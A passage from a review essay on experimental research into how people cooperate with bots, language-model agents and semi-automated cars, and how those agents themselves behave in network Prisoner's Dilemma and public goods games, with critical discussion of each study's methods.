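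The groups played 20 rounds of the standard public goods game, with 20 tokens per person in each round. In some groups, players could also reward or punish one another after seeing what each had contributed. Either action cost 4 tokens. A reward gave the other player 12 tokens, and a punishment took 12 away.

| Condition | How much less people gave if they thought their partners were machines (95% interval, in tokens) |
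|---|---|
| Only the total contribution visible | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| Individual contributions visible | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Rewards | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Punishments | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Rewards and punishments | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions when used alone, but a gap remained between people who thought their partners were machines and people who knew their partners were human. When both rewards and punishments were available, the gap was no longer detectable. People who thought their partners were machines gave 1.8 tokens more than in groups with only one of the two, while those who knew their partners were human gave about 1 token less, although that drop may be due to chance. Part of the gap may therefore have closed because people cooperated less with each other.

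Makovi and colleagues suggest that people were trying to find out how little they could give a machine and still receive rewards. When only rewards were available, people who thought they were playing with machines contributed less after receiving two or three rewards. They did not cut their contributions in this way when punishment was also possible. Players punished only about 4% of the time they could, so the possibility of punishment may have been enough. The researchers arrived at their explanation after looking at the data, so it needs a separate test.

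The design isolates the effect of the label, but the gap also includes people's reactions to each other. Everyone in a "machine" group believed the others were machines. If Ana gave less because she thought Ben was a machine, Ben received less from the pool and might then cut his own contribution. The gap over 20 rounds may therefore be larger than any one person's initial reluctance.

In an additional comparison, Makovi and colleagues found that people who believed only one or two of the other group members were machines contributed as much as people who believed their group was entirely human. Withholding a contribution from the machines would also have hurt the humans. The same is true in networks where a player makes one choice for all neighbours, so a few known bots in such a network may do less harm than experiments with pairs suggest. Makovi and colleagues tested this only without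 individual feedback, rewards or punishments.

### Partners that can talk

Many of the bots in earlier experiments couldn't hold a conversation. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) used agents based on the language model GPT-4 in a Prisoner's Dilemma with 1,152 students in China. In each of ten rounds, participants met a new partner, exchanged two messages each, and then chose whether to cooperate. In half the conditions, they knew whether their partners were humans or machines.

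Wang and colleagues gave each agent one of three personalities. Selfish agents looked after their own interests, and cooperative agents tried to help their partner. Fair agents balanced their own interests against the common interest, with a slight preference for their own. The researchers never instructed an agent to cooperate or defect.

People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people, but significantly less with cooperative and selfish agents. This was so even though cooperative agents kept their promises consistently and fair agents occasionally broke theirs. Wang and colleagues suggest that fair agents elicited more cooperation because they resembled people, who are willing to cooperate but stop if others don't. A selfish person has no reason not to exploit a partner they know will always cooperate.

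The study doesn't show that broken promises cause people to cooperate. The three kinds of agent differed in other ways, and a fair agent may have defected because it had met defectors. A better test would use a rule to make otherwise identical agents break promises at different rates.

There may have been a machine penalty even though cooperation rates were equal. People and fair agents agreed to cooperate more often than pairs of people did, but people broke their promises to fair agents more often than their promises to each other. The agents may have offset people's weaker sense of obligation by being better at reaching agreements. To test the effect of being told that a partner is a machine, experimenters would have to pair some participants with a fair agent and tell them it was a person.

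Wang and colleagues also ran sessions in which participants knew only that a partner might be a machine or a human, and the main results were the same. This suggests that the agents' behaviour, not just their label, explains why the cooperative and selfish agents did worse.

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested whether conversation helps people cooperate when they stay with the same partner for several rounds. At two British universities, 234 people played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted five rounds on average. Most participants knew they were playing an AI based on GPT-5.2, and they started afresh with it in each game. The rest played other people.

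| Partner and communication | Rounds in which both players cooperated |
|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 45% |
| AI, chat before the first round | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 83% |
| Person, chat before every round | 69% |

These rates partly reflect the AI's own behaviour, because it started nearly every game by cooperating and seldom defected first. People themselves cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with one chat at the start, and 85% with a chat before every round. In that last condition, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person. The difference was borderline significant overall and no longer distinguishable from zero in the last three games.

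Participants had a selfish reason to cooperate in these games. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. Someone who defected while the other cooperated earned 37. Without chat, the AI mostly played tit-for-tat. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a participant who always cooperated would earn 150 points in an average game of five rounds, while one who always defected would earn 105 (37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four). Yet Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of participants always defected when they couldn't chat. One conversation may have been enough to show them that the AI would cooperate if they did.

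People also seemed to use different strategies with the two kinds of partner. With chat before every round, an estimated 40% played tit-for-tat against a person and none did against the AI, where the most common strategy was to cooperate whatever the partner did. People may not reciprocate with an AI, or they may have had little reason to retaliate. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation look identical until somebody defects, and Anwar and Georgalos note that only 16% of the rounds in these games with the AI came after a defection.

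The comparison with human partners has other weaknesses. People had two minutes to chat with the AI but only 40 seconds to chat with each other, and the two groups came from different universities. Anwar and Georgalos also didn't test human pairs without chat, so they can't tell whether people who couldn't chat cooperated less with the AI than they would have with a person. Their result shows that a talkative and reliable AI can get as much cooperation as an ordinary person. Wang and colleagues found something similar with fair agents.

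### Effects on the next person

Meeting a bot can also affect how people treat the next human they meet. Harrell and Traeger studied this in two experiments, with 83,411 decisions by 4,171 people in the United States. Each person first played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a programmed partner, which the experimenters described as either a bot or another participant. The partner always cooperated, always defected, played tit-for-tat, or chose at random. Participants then played ten rounds with a new partner they knew was human.

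People cooperated less with partners they thought were bots, as in earlier research. They increasingly exploited bots that always cooperated. With bots that always defected, they eventually cooperated more than they did with supposed humans who did the same, perhaps to find out whether the bot would respond.

When participants moved on to a human partner, the label and behaviour of their first partner still affected how much they cooperated. The table gives odds ratios, where a ratio below 1 means less cooperation with the new partner. It compares the strategies with choosing at random.

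| First partner | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Described as a bot, not a person | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Played tit-for-tat | 3.11 | 1.93 |
| Always cooperated | 1.86 | 1.60 |
| Always defected | No difference at first, then a decline | No difference at first, then a decline |

In the second experiment, playing with a partner labelled a bot would lower a participant's chance of cooperating with the new person from 50% to about 43%. Playing with a tit-for-tat partner rather than a random one would raise that chance from 50% to about 66%. A tit-for-tat bot could therefore more than offset the effect of its label, but a person who played the same way would lead to even more cooperation.

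The first experiment probably exaggerated these effects. Harrell and Traeger paired people whose first partners had been of the same kind, so two people who had both met a defecting bot could discourage each other further. People who had played a bot were also more likely to suspect that their next partner was not real. In the second experiment, people were paired regardless of their first partner, and this difference in suspicion disappeared. The effect of the bot label became smaller but remained significant.

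In the second experiment, the benefit of a cooperative first partner faded by the fifth round after tit-for-tat and by the third after unconditional cooperation. The harm from a first partner that always defected took a few rounds to appear and then persisted to the end. These effects did not differ significantly in strength between first partners who were supposedly bots and those who were supposedly people.

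Harrell and Traeger think that people feel less empathy for bots and that this affects how they treat the next person. Before playing, participants who expected a bot reported less empathy for their partner. Accounting for this difference in empathy reduced the label's effect on their later behavior by about a third. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experimenters did not vary empathy itself. They also suggest that people may find it confusing to switch from a predictable bot to a person.

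The estimates also adjust for how much each participant cooperated in the first ten rounds, which the first partner had influenced. They therefore describe the first partner's effect on later cooperation beyond the change already seen in those rounds, and may miss some of the total effect.

### Could the effect spread through a network?

Each participant in this experiment had two partners, one after the other, and was not part of a network. The effect could spread further, but this is an inference from these results and from how people respond to neighbours in other experiments.

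Suppose Ana has just interacted with a partner she knows is a bot, and her chance of cooperating with Ben is 43% instead of 50%. Ben is cooperating, and so are two of his other three neighbours. Under the 2013 formula for how people respond to their neighbours, his chance of defecting next is 16% if Ana cooperates and 40% if she doesn't. The drop in Ana's cooperation therefore raises his chance of defecting by less than two percentage points. If Carla responds to Ben in the same way, her chance of defecting rises by less than half a point.

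The effect of a single encounter with a bot would thus fade quickly, which fits Suri and Watts's finding that bots had no visible influence beyond their own neighbours. But if all four of Ben's neighbours had dealt with bots, his chance of defecting would rise by roughly 6 to 9 percentage points, about as much as Ana's cooperation originally fell. People would then keep discouraging each other from cooperating even after the bots had gone. Cooperation could spread in the same way, so tit-for-tat bots might help the whole network, but their benefit faded within a few rounds even in pairs.

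In Harrell and Traeger's chain experiment, participants played the same game with known bots and known people, and knowing about the bots made almost no difference to how much they gave to people. This is a reason for caution about the conclusions above. Perhaps people separate their treatment of bots and people more easily when they deal with both at once than when a person replaces a bot. Harrell and Traeger suggest testing larger networks where people have several partners or can change their ties.

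### What disclosure may cost

These results suggest that, if the only aim were to raise cooperation, it would often be better to hide that a player is a bot. When people took a tit-for-tat bot for a human, they cooperated more, both with it and with the next person, than when the same bot was honestly labelled. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' result supports the same conclusion.

Covert bots deceive people about whom they are dealing with. Makovi and colleagues point out that many new codes of ethics for AI require transparency. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues argue that hiding that a partner is a machine could backfire, because people who can't be sure whether a partner is human may start to exploit other humans too. The experiments with covert bots are usually short, and researchers in several of them reveal the deception at the end, so they can't show how cooperation would change if people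 gradually found out that such bots were common.

The effect of disclosing that a partner is a machine also varies widely. Americans in the Trust game were less than half as likely to cooperate with a known AI as with a person. In Harrell and Traeger's chain, knowing about the bots lowered giving by only about 8%. Shirado and Christakis's bots, which helped people drop defectors, still worked when people knew they were bots.

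A designer can also change how a disclosed machine behaves. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues warn that people may find AI easier to exploit if companies and lawmakers assure them that it will always be benevolent. Wang and colleagues' fair agents avoided that problem by sometimes defecting, and the AI in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment avoided it by retaliating. Both also talked to their partners, who knew they were dealing with a machine.

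## Can machine assistance stop people reciprocating with each other?

A machine that assists a person can affect how people treat each other, even though it is not a neighbour whom others can help or shun, because it can change what happens when people fail to cooperate. Researchers have studied this effect with cars that brake or steer by themselves when two drivers meet head-on.

### Two drivers on a single-lane road

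Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, used the chicken game. Ana and Ben drive towards each other on a road with one lane. A driver who can stay on the road the whole way gets a benefit b. Swerving off the road costs time and effort worth c, which is less than b. If neither swerves, they crash and both get nothing. With automatic steering, both cars swerve by themselves just before a crash, and each driver gets b − c*, where c* is the cost of the automatic swerve. Ana's payoffs are:

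| Ana's choice | Ben goes straight | Ben swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0, or b − c* with automatic steering | b |
| Swerve | b − c | b − c |

Suppose b is 10 and c is 4. Without assistance, Ana gets more by swerving if Ben goes straight (6 instead of 0) and by going straight if he swerves (10 instead of 6). Her best choice depends on his, which she can't know in a single meeting.

If they meet repeatedly, they can take turns. Ana swerves in one round and Ben in the next, so each earns 16 over two rounds, or 8 on average. If both always swerve, each averages only 6. If Ana always swerves while Ben drives straight on, they earn the same total as by taking turns, but Ben averages 10 and Ana 6. Taking turns gives the pair the highest possible total and divides it equally. It requires reciprocity, because whoever swerves first has no guarantee that the other will swerve in the next round.

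Now suppose the cars steer automatically and the automatic swerve costs 3. Ana gets 6 if she swerves, whatever Ben does. If she goes straight, she gets 7 when Ben also goes straight and 10 when he swerves. Going straight is better for her in both cases, so she no longer has to guess what he will do. If the automatic swerve cost 4, the same as a manual one, going straight would still never be worse than swerving.

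Shirado and colleagues say that this turns the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma, since each driver does best by defecting whatever the other does. The match is not exact, because two cooperators in a Prisoner's Dilemma earn more than two defectors, while here two drivers who both swerve get 6 each and two who both go straight get 7. They would do better by taking turns, which would give them 8 each on average. But taking turns is better only if the automatic swerve costs more than half as much as a manual one. If it cost 1, drivers who always went straight would get 9 each, and there would be no dilemma.

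### Driving robot cars over the internet

Shirado and colleagues recruited 300 people through Mechanical Turk and put them into pairs. Each person used a web browser to drive a palm-sized robot car through a model landscape, watching through a camera on the car. Each pair played ten rounds. The two cars started at opposite ends of a road, and a car that left the road lost 75% of its speed. In each round, a driver's bonus started at $1.50 and fell steadily to zero over 30 seconds. Drivers who crashed got no bonus.

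The main experiment had 120 pairs of drivers. Every car warned its driver of an obstacle close ahead, and manual cars did nothing more. Cars with automatic braking also stopped once, but the drivers still had to decide who would give way. Cars with automatic steering swerved at the last moment if the driver hadn't. Other cars had both systems. Both drivers in a pair had the same assistance and knew this.

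Half of the pairs could also send each other two preset messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!". A message appeared above the sender's car, so the other driver could see it only while that car was in view.

Each combination of assistance and messaging had 15 pairs, who played 150 rounds in total. This is the share of rounds in which drivers took turns giving way:

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
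|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Messages significantly increased turn-taking, even though drivers had only two to choose from. Without messages, automatic braking raised the share of rounds in which one driver gave way from 34.6% to 48.6%, but its effect on turn-taking was not significant. A few pairs could account for much of the turn-taking. For example, 24.7% of 150 rounds is 37, which four pairs could have played.

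The result for automatic steering is much harder to attribute to chance, because none of the 30 pairs ever took turns. Without messages, one driver gave way to the other in only 4.7% of rounds.

Automatic steering also significantly reduced crashes, but automatic braking did not. Manual pairs without messages crashed in 10.7% of rounds. Drivers with automatic steering reached the goal 2.5 seconds sooner on average. When messages were available, those drivers earned 65.4 cents per round, compared with 55.8 cents for manual drivers.

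Drivers with automatic steering earned more than those in any other condition, including the drivers who successfully took turns. Shirado and colleagues had expected automatic steering to make pairs worse off by discouraging them from taking turns. No pair with automatic steering took turns, though they might have earned even more if they had.

Shirado and colleagues describe the extra earnings as a 14.7% "surcharge" that manual drivers paid for the opportunity to reciprocate. But the drivers did not choose their condition, so this figure does not measure how much they valued that opportunity. A survey after the game suggests they cared about more than money. People were more satisfied with a partner who had given way to them, regardless of how much they had earned.

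### Why braking and steering had different effects

For two drivers to start taking turns, one has to swerve early enough for the other to notice and drive on, and the other has to swerve in the next round. Shirado and colleagues found that slow driving and early swerves helped with the first step, while messages helped with the second.

Drivers with automatic braking slowed down, which gave them time to see what their partner was doing, whereas drivers with automatic steering sped up. Those with automatic steering had not swerved before the warning on at least 96% of occasions, and they usually let the car swerve for them. When one of them did swerve first, it was probably too late for the other to benefit.

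Automatic steering also discouraged communication. Manual drivers sent at least one message 42.3% of the time, compared with 15.3% for drivers with automatic steering, whose cars had often passed each other before the message arrived. But a lack of messages can't fully explain why turn-taking disappeared, because drivers with automatic braking sent messages only 27.7% of the time and still took turns at least as often as manual drivers.

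Shirado and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that automatic braking supports a person's decision, whereas automatic steering replaces it and so makes people self-centred. To measure this, they compared how much each driver's choices helped or hindered the other driver. By this measure, purely self-interested driving rose from 13.6% of cases with manual cars to 79.3% with automatic steering. However, automatic swerves did not count in a driver's favour, so those who left the swerve to the car were classed as self-interested almost by definition.

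The two systems also affect the payoffs differently. With automatic braking, drivers who both insist on going straight still crash and get nothing. With automatic steering, such drivers get most of the benefit. People may therefore have stopped giving way because going straight now had a higher payoff, rather than because the car had taken over their decision.

### Cars with both systems

The pairs whose cars had both systems help to separate these explanations. Their cars stopped once, and if the drivers kept going, the cars slowed by 75% and then swerved. An automatic swerve therefore reduced a driver's payoff more than a manual one. If it reduces the payoff by 6 in the earlier example, Ana gets 4 by going straight against Ben and 6 by swerving. Her best choice again depends on what Ben does, and taking turns again gives each driver the highest payoff they can both get.

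Without messages, these drivers behaved much like those with automatic braking alone, so they seem to have understood that relying on the automatic swerve lowered their payoffs. Messages greatly increased turn-taking among manual drivers but made no difference to these pairs, who sent them only 17.7% of the time. Shirado and colleagues conclude that payoffs do not fully explain the behavior. When the cars prevent head-on crashes, drivers may stop seeing the narrow road as a shared problem.

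That may be right, but the combined systems also weakened the incentive to give way. In a manual car, Ana gets 0 points instead of 6 if she refuses to swerve for a driver who goes straight. With both systems, she loses only 2 points by refusing. A better test would keep the payoffs the same and vary only whether the driver or the car decides when to swerve.

### After the assistance is switched off

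In a supplementary experiment, 30 further pairs, all able to send messages, changed systems after the fifth round. Half started with manual cars and then received automatic steering. These pairs quickly began giving way less, driving faster and sending fewer messages.

The other half began with automatic steering and then lost it. Shirado and colleagues found no significant increase in giving way among them compared with pairs who kept it throughout. Those who lost it also didn't noticeably change how they drove or used messages. The researchers suggest that reciprocity takes time and effort to rebuild once people are used to the assistance.

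This is weaker evidence than the complete absence of turn-taking in the main experiment. Fifteen pairs are too few to rule out a partial recovery, and they had only five rounds to recover. Manual drivers with messages took turns in only about a quarter of rounds even when they had never had assistance. To show that automatic steering has a lasting effect, the researchers would need to compare pairs who had just lost it with new pairs starting in manual cars.

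### Physical and virtual cars

People might reciprocate less in a virtual world, where nothing real can crash. Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, compared 60 pairs driving physical robot cars with 60 pairs driving virtual cars that moved and handled in nearly the same way. Participants knew which kind they were driving. Half of the pairs in each group had automatic steering, and half could send messages. These are the results without automatic steering:

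| Cars | Messages | Rounds with a crash | Rounds with turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual | No | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| Virtual | Yes | 22.7% | 17.3% |
| Physical | No | 11.3% | 4.7% |
| Physical | Yes | 10.7% | 24.7% |

Drivers of physical cars crashed less than drivers of virtual cars. They also took turns more often, but only when they could send messages. Shirado and colleagues suggest that a physical setting makes the other person seem more real, which makes messages more effective. Without messages, people in physical cars waited longer before swerving, which made it harder for the other driver to take advantage of the free road.

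No pair with automatic steering took turns in either kind of car, with or without messages. One driver with automatic steering wrote afterwards that they weren't "really concerned about the other driver". Drivers who steered physical cars manually often referred to themselves and their partner as "we".

Half of the 120 pairs in the 2025 experiment may already have been reported in 2023. The results for physical cars are almost identical in both years, and Shirado and colleagues do not say whether they recruited new drivers for the later experiment. They cite one plan registered in 2022 for the driving experiment and another registered in 2023 for a virtual version. If they reused the earlier data, only the 60 pairs with virtual cars are new. Even then, the new data would include 30 pairs with automatic steering, none of which took turns.

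### Programming a car in advance

Handing a decision to a car can also make people more cooperative. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) found that people cooperated more when they programmed a car than when they drove themselves.

Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with three other people. In each of ten rounds, their simulated car stopped and they chose whether to turn on the air conditioning, which would make them more comfortable but use energy. Half the participants decided on the spot, and the other half programmed the car beforehand. Those who programmed it were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning off, regardless of how selfish or selfless they considered themselves.

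*Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2019) reports that de Melo and colleagues repeated the result in larger experiments, with 1,225 participants in all. Even when people could change the program at any time, they still programmed their cars to be more cooperative. The difference appeared whether the other players cooperated or competed.

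The researchers argue that people who plan ahead pay less attention to the immediate reward for being selfish. In *Social Function of Emotions* (Gratch, 2019), a report on the grant that funded some of this work, Gratch says the team had expected people to make their machines less fair than they were themselves, and that the reason for the opposite result is unclear.

Other experiments support the basic finding. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* reports more cooperation when people programmed a vehicle in advance than when they dealt with others directly. In the game about averting a shared loss, Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that cooperation and group success increased when participants had a bot play for them.

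People who program a car in advance still decide for themselves whether to cooperate. They just decide earlier, and each choice has the same payoffs as before. Automatic steering takes over at the last moment and follows a rule the driver did not choose. It also removes the risk of a head-on crash, which had given both drivers a reason to pay attention to each other.

Cooperation also differs between these two games. Four people can all leave their air conditioning off at the same time, and each contribution helps. In the chicken game, if Ana and Ben both become more generous and swerve, they both lose time and neither gains from the other's sacrifice. To do better, they have to agree on who gives way each time. De Melo and colleagues' result therefore does not show that drivers who programmed their cars would take turns.

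An experiment could test this by letting drivers program when their car gives way. For example, Ana could program her car to give way if Ben's car gave way in the previous round and to go straight if it didn't. If both cars followed this rule and only one of them gave way at the start, they would take turns perfectly from then on, although neither driver would make any decisions on the road. So a machine can replace people's decisions without ending turn-taking. Whether turn-taking continues depends largely on the rule the machine follows and on whether people can choose that rule.

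Designers could also build assistance around the relationship between two people. *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI* (Shirado, 2025), a set of slides, describes an experiment in which people received message suggestions from GPT-4 while they chatted with a partner, then played a Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-4 based some suggestions only on the user's survey answers, and others also on the partner's answers and whether the two belonged to the same group. Shirado presents the second kind as a possible remedy for the individualism he saw in the driving experiments. Unlike automatic steering, these suggestions let the person decide whether to cooperate.

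### From two drivers to traffic

All the driving experiments used isolated pairs, so they can't show how assistance would affect cooperation across a network. Two people who meet ten times in a row can easily return a favour, but drivers on a busy road may never see each other again. They might instead pass a favour on to somebody else or follow a local custom, such as letting an oncoming car turn left first when the light changes, as drivers often do in Pittsburgh. The experiments do not show whether automatic steering would weaken such customs, or whether drivers who are used to it would treat the next person differently, as some people did after playing with a bot.

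Both drivers in each pair also had the same assistance, which drivers on real roads often do not. Suppose only Ana's car can steer automatically, and its swerve costs her 3. She does best to go straight whatever Ben does. If Ben knows this, he can also go straight and let her car move out of his way. He then earns 10 every round and she earns 7. Taking turns would give each of them an average of 8, so Ben would have no financial reason to agree. Among many drivers, the effect would depend on how common automatic steering was and whether people could tell which cars had it.

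## Do language model agents reciprocate on networks as people do?

Most of the bots in experiments with people followed rules that researchers had written in advance. A language model has no such rule, so researchers have to test whether it reciprocates, by describing the game to it in words and recording what it chooses. Some want to know because companies increasingly use these models as agents that act for people. Others hope to use the models as cheap substitutes for human participants, which would require the models to respond to their neighbours as people do.

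### How a language model becomes a player

In every round, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues queried a model separately for each position in the network. The first prompt describes the agent as a volunteer in a social experiment who should earn as many points as possible, and explains the payoffs with examples. It calls the two choices green and brown, because the words "cooperate" and "defect" might lead the model to recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma and draw on its training about that game.

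Each later prompt lists the choices and payoffs of the agent and its neighbours in the previous round, then asks for a new choice. It leaves out earlier rounds, whereas a person may remember that a neighbour defected five rounds ago. The software also adjusts each neighbour's payoff for its number of ties, as the original experiment did. If Ana has four neighbours, and one is a hub that has 16 neighbours and earned 80 points, her prompt shows the hub's payoff as 80 × 4/16 = 20.

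The model replies with a colour and a short explanation, but only the colour affects the game. If the software can't read the reply, it tries up to ten times and then records cooperation, though this never happened with the model in the main experiments.

The prompt also falsely stated that the neighbours were human. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues say this substantially affected the agents' behaviour, but give no figures. Labelling a partner as human or machine may therefore affect the behaviour of language models as well as people.

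### Repeating the Spanish experiment without people

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They reused the grid, the hub-dominated network, the payoffs and the sequence of reshuffled neighbours from the experiment with Spanish high-school students.

Cooperation on the grid varied widely between models, although they all received the same instructions. Qwen3 cooperated most, and Llama 4 came closest to the students' average. Two Llama models that developers had modified to change the effects of alignment training also behaved differently from the originals.

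The researchers picked Llama 4 from nine models for the remaining tests because it matched the students on the grid. Like the students' cooperation, its agents' cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and was about as high on the grid as on the hub-dominated network. Since the model was chosen for its match on the grid, the other three conditions are a fairer test of average cooperation. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates.

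| Condition | People, average | People, spread | Llama 4, average | Llama 4, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed | 0.368 | 0.170 | 0.291 | 0.069 |
| Hubs, fixed | 0.405 | 0.158 | 0.314 | 0.148 |
| Grid, reshuffled | 0.292 | 0.209 | 0.238 | 0.047 |
| Hubs, reshuffled | 0.322 | 0.209 | 0.361 | 0.089 |

On the hub-dominated network, the students cooperated less when their neighbours kept changing, while the agents cooperated more. The agents' cooperation rates also differed too little from one another. If every agent on the fixed grid had had a 29.1% chance of cooperating in each of the 51 rounds, chance would have produced a spread of about 0.064, almost as large as the actual one. The students' spread was about two and a half times what chance would produce. Qwen3's agents also varied too little. The grid results changed little when the researchers adjusted the randomness of Llama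 4's word choice or told it that it was a student.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ranked people and agents separately from least to most cooperative and averaged the gap in cooperation between those of equal rank. On the fixed grid, the average gap was 0.101. Hypothetical players who all cooperated at random at the average human rate came closer to people, with a gap of 0.085, although they had the advantage of matching the human average by design.

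### Similar averages from different rules

The students were moody conditional cooperators, so their last move strongly affected their next one. On the fixed grid they repeated their last choice 64% of the time, compared with 58% for the agents. Together with the average cooperation rates, these figures imply the following:

| Last move | Chance that a person cooperates next | Chance that an agent cooperates next |
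|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 51% | 28% |
| Defected | 28% | 30% |

On average, then, an agent's last move made almost no difference to its next. The agents responded to their neighbours, often more strongly than the students did. On the grid, agents that had just defected became more likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated, the opposite of the students' pattern.

Very different rules can produce the same average cooperation rate. Suppose 37% of a group cooperates. If 51% of the cooperators continue and 29% of the defectors switch to cooperating, 37% will cooperate in the next round too. The rate also stays at 37% if only 10% of the cooperators continue and 53% of the defectors switch, or if everybody ignores the past and cooperates with a probability of 37%. But a bot that always cooperates could not influence people who ignore the past. A simulation with the right average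 could therefore incorrectly predict what would happen if someone added bots or changed the ties.

Some of the students may have played without any stable strategy, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also replaced 20% of the agents with players that chose at random. On the fixed grid, the rise and fall of cooperation then followed the human pattern more closely, and individual cooperation rates varied more. The average error in how agents responded to different levels of neighbour cooperation after cooperating themselves fell from 39 percentage points to 25. When neighbours were reshuffled, however, adding random players made the cooperation curve follow the human one less closely.

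The researchers don't claim that adding random players makes the model human-like, and their other tests show why a better fit can mislead. When 90% of the players chose at random, the error after cooperating fell to about 3 points, even though those players ignored their neighbours. Students who had just cooperated did so again about half the time, the same rate a coin toss would produce. But overall cooperation was further from the human level than with no random players.

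### Do fixed ties matter to the agents?

Han, Battu and colleagues (2025), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, repeated Rand and colleagues' ring experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They told the models to pretend to be human and ran each condition five times. With two neighbours and a benefit six times the cost, GPT-4 cooperated more with changing neighbours than on a fixed ring, the opposite of what people had done. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the payoffs or the number of neighbours, and its cooperation tended to rise one round and fall the next.

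Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, also found that agents cooperated often when their partners changed. Several open models cooperated more than 80% of the time under this condition, while people in the comparison experiment cooperated 28.5% of the time.

Han, Battu and colleagues conclude that language models lack people's norms of reciprocity, but their results for GPT-4 are less clear-cut. GPT-4 tended to cooperate more when the benefit-to-cost ratio was at least as large as the number of neighbours. In another test, described in detail in the study's 2024 preprint, the researchers gave an agent four cooperative neighbours and gradually replaced them with defectors. GPT-4 cooperated at a high rate at first and defected more as the number of defectors grew. It therefore cooperated conditionally, even though fixed ties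 did not raise its overall rate of cooperation.

Agents can also respond to the general level of cooperation around them without reciprocating with any particular neighbour. In simulations in *NetworkGames* (2025), cooperation fell from about 45% to 25% when the researchers withheld information about the neighbourhood's behaviour. Removing the history between two agents made little difference. The researchers think the agents' assigned personalities influenced them more than any tit-for-tat calculation.

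Some simulations add a rule for changing strategy to the language model. deCurto and deZarza (2026) found that network shape affected how much agents cooperated and how equally they benefited in groups of up to 80 agents. They also concluded that the agents needed update rules from evolutionary game theory to coordinate, so their results don't show what the models would do without those rules.

### Networks the agents can change

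*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2025) let eight agents change their ties over 16 rounds, with the same starting money and payoffs as Shirado and Christakis's game. After choosing, an agent could drop a randomly selected neighbour or add a randomly selected stranger, based on what that player had just done.

The researchers used three starting networks: a small-world network, which is mostly a regular ring with a few random ties, a hub-dominated network and a random one. When all eight agents ran on the same model, they cooperated at these rates:

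| Model | Small-world | Hub-dominated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 | 19% | 47% | 76% |
| Phi-3 | 32% | 40% | 43% |

Agents can cooperate often without reciprocating. In other games, Fardnia and colleagues mixed all four models, with two agents from each. Mistral's agents still always cooperated on the hub-dominated and random networks, although Phi-3's agents defected about two-thirds of the time. Gemma 3 behaved more like a conditional cooperator. On the small-world network, it cooperated 19% of the time with copies of itself and 44% of the time in mixed groups.

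Fardnia and colleagues credit the random structure with raising cooperation, but the networks also differed in their number of ties. In the mixed games, agents started with an average of 6.25 neighbours on the small-world network and 2.5 on the random one. Cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour, or about 31 cents in the first round on the small-world network and 13 cents on the random one, which could explain much of the difference in cooperation. *NetworkGames*, by contrast, reports that agents were better off on regular networks than on random ones.

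Unlike people in similar games, the agents did little to exclude defectors. By the third round of the mixed games, agents on the small-world network had an average of 6.5 neighbours out of a possible seven, even though the Phi-3 agents usually defected.

Small changes to the instructions had a large effect. Agents cooperated 65% of the time with neutral instructions, 93% when told to maximise society's wealth, and 89% when told to maximise their own. The last figure is surprising because defecting always earns more in the current round. The agents may have been taking later rounds into account, but the experiment didn't test this. Fardnia and colleagues averaged several runs without saying how many, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

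### The same game with different numbers and words

Multiplying every payoff by the same number should make no difference to a player who cares only about the payoffs, because it changes nothing about which choice is better. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with five commercial models in 10,000 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds in each game. The researchers multiplied the payoffs by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and found these ranges of cooperation:

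| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok mostly defected when the numbers were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were larger, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative. The largest changes came at the low end of the scale. This could affect comparisons between network experiments, because Fardnia and colleagues used 5 and 10 cents, written as fractions of a dollar, while Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used 7 and 10 points.

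Each agent also received a line that described it as either cooperative or selfish. When none of the payoffs exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if the line called them selfish. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when called cooperative, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when called selfish. Han, Huynh and colleagues don't know why the selfish label increased cooperation.

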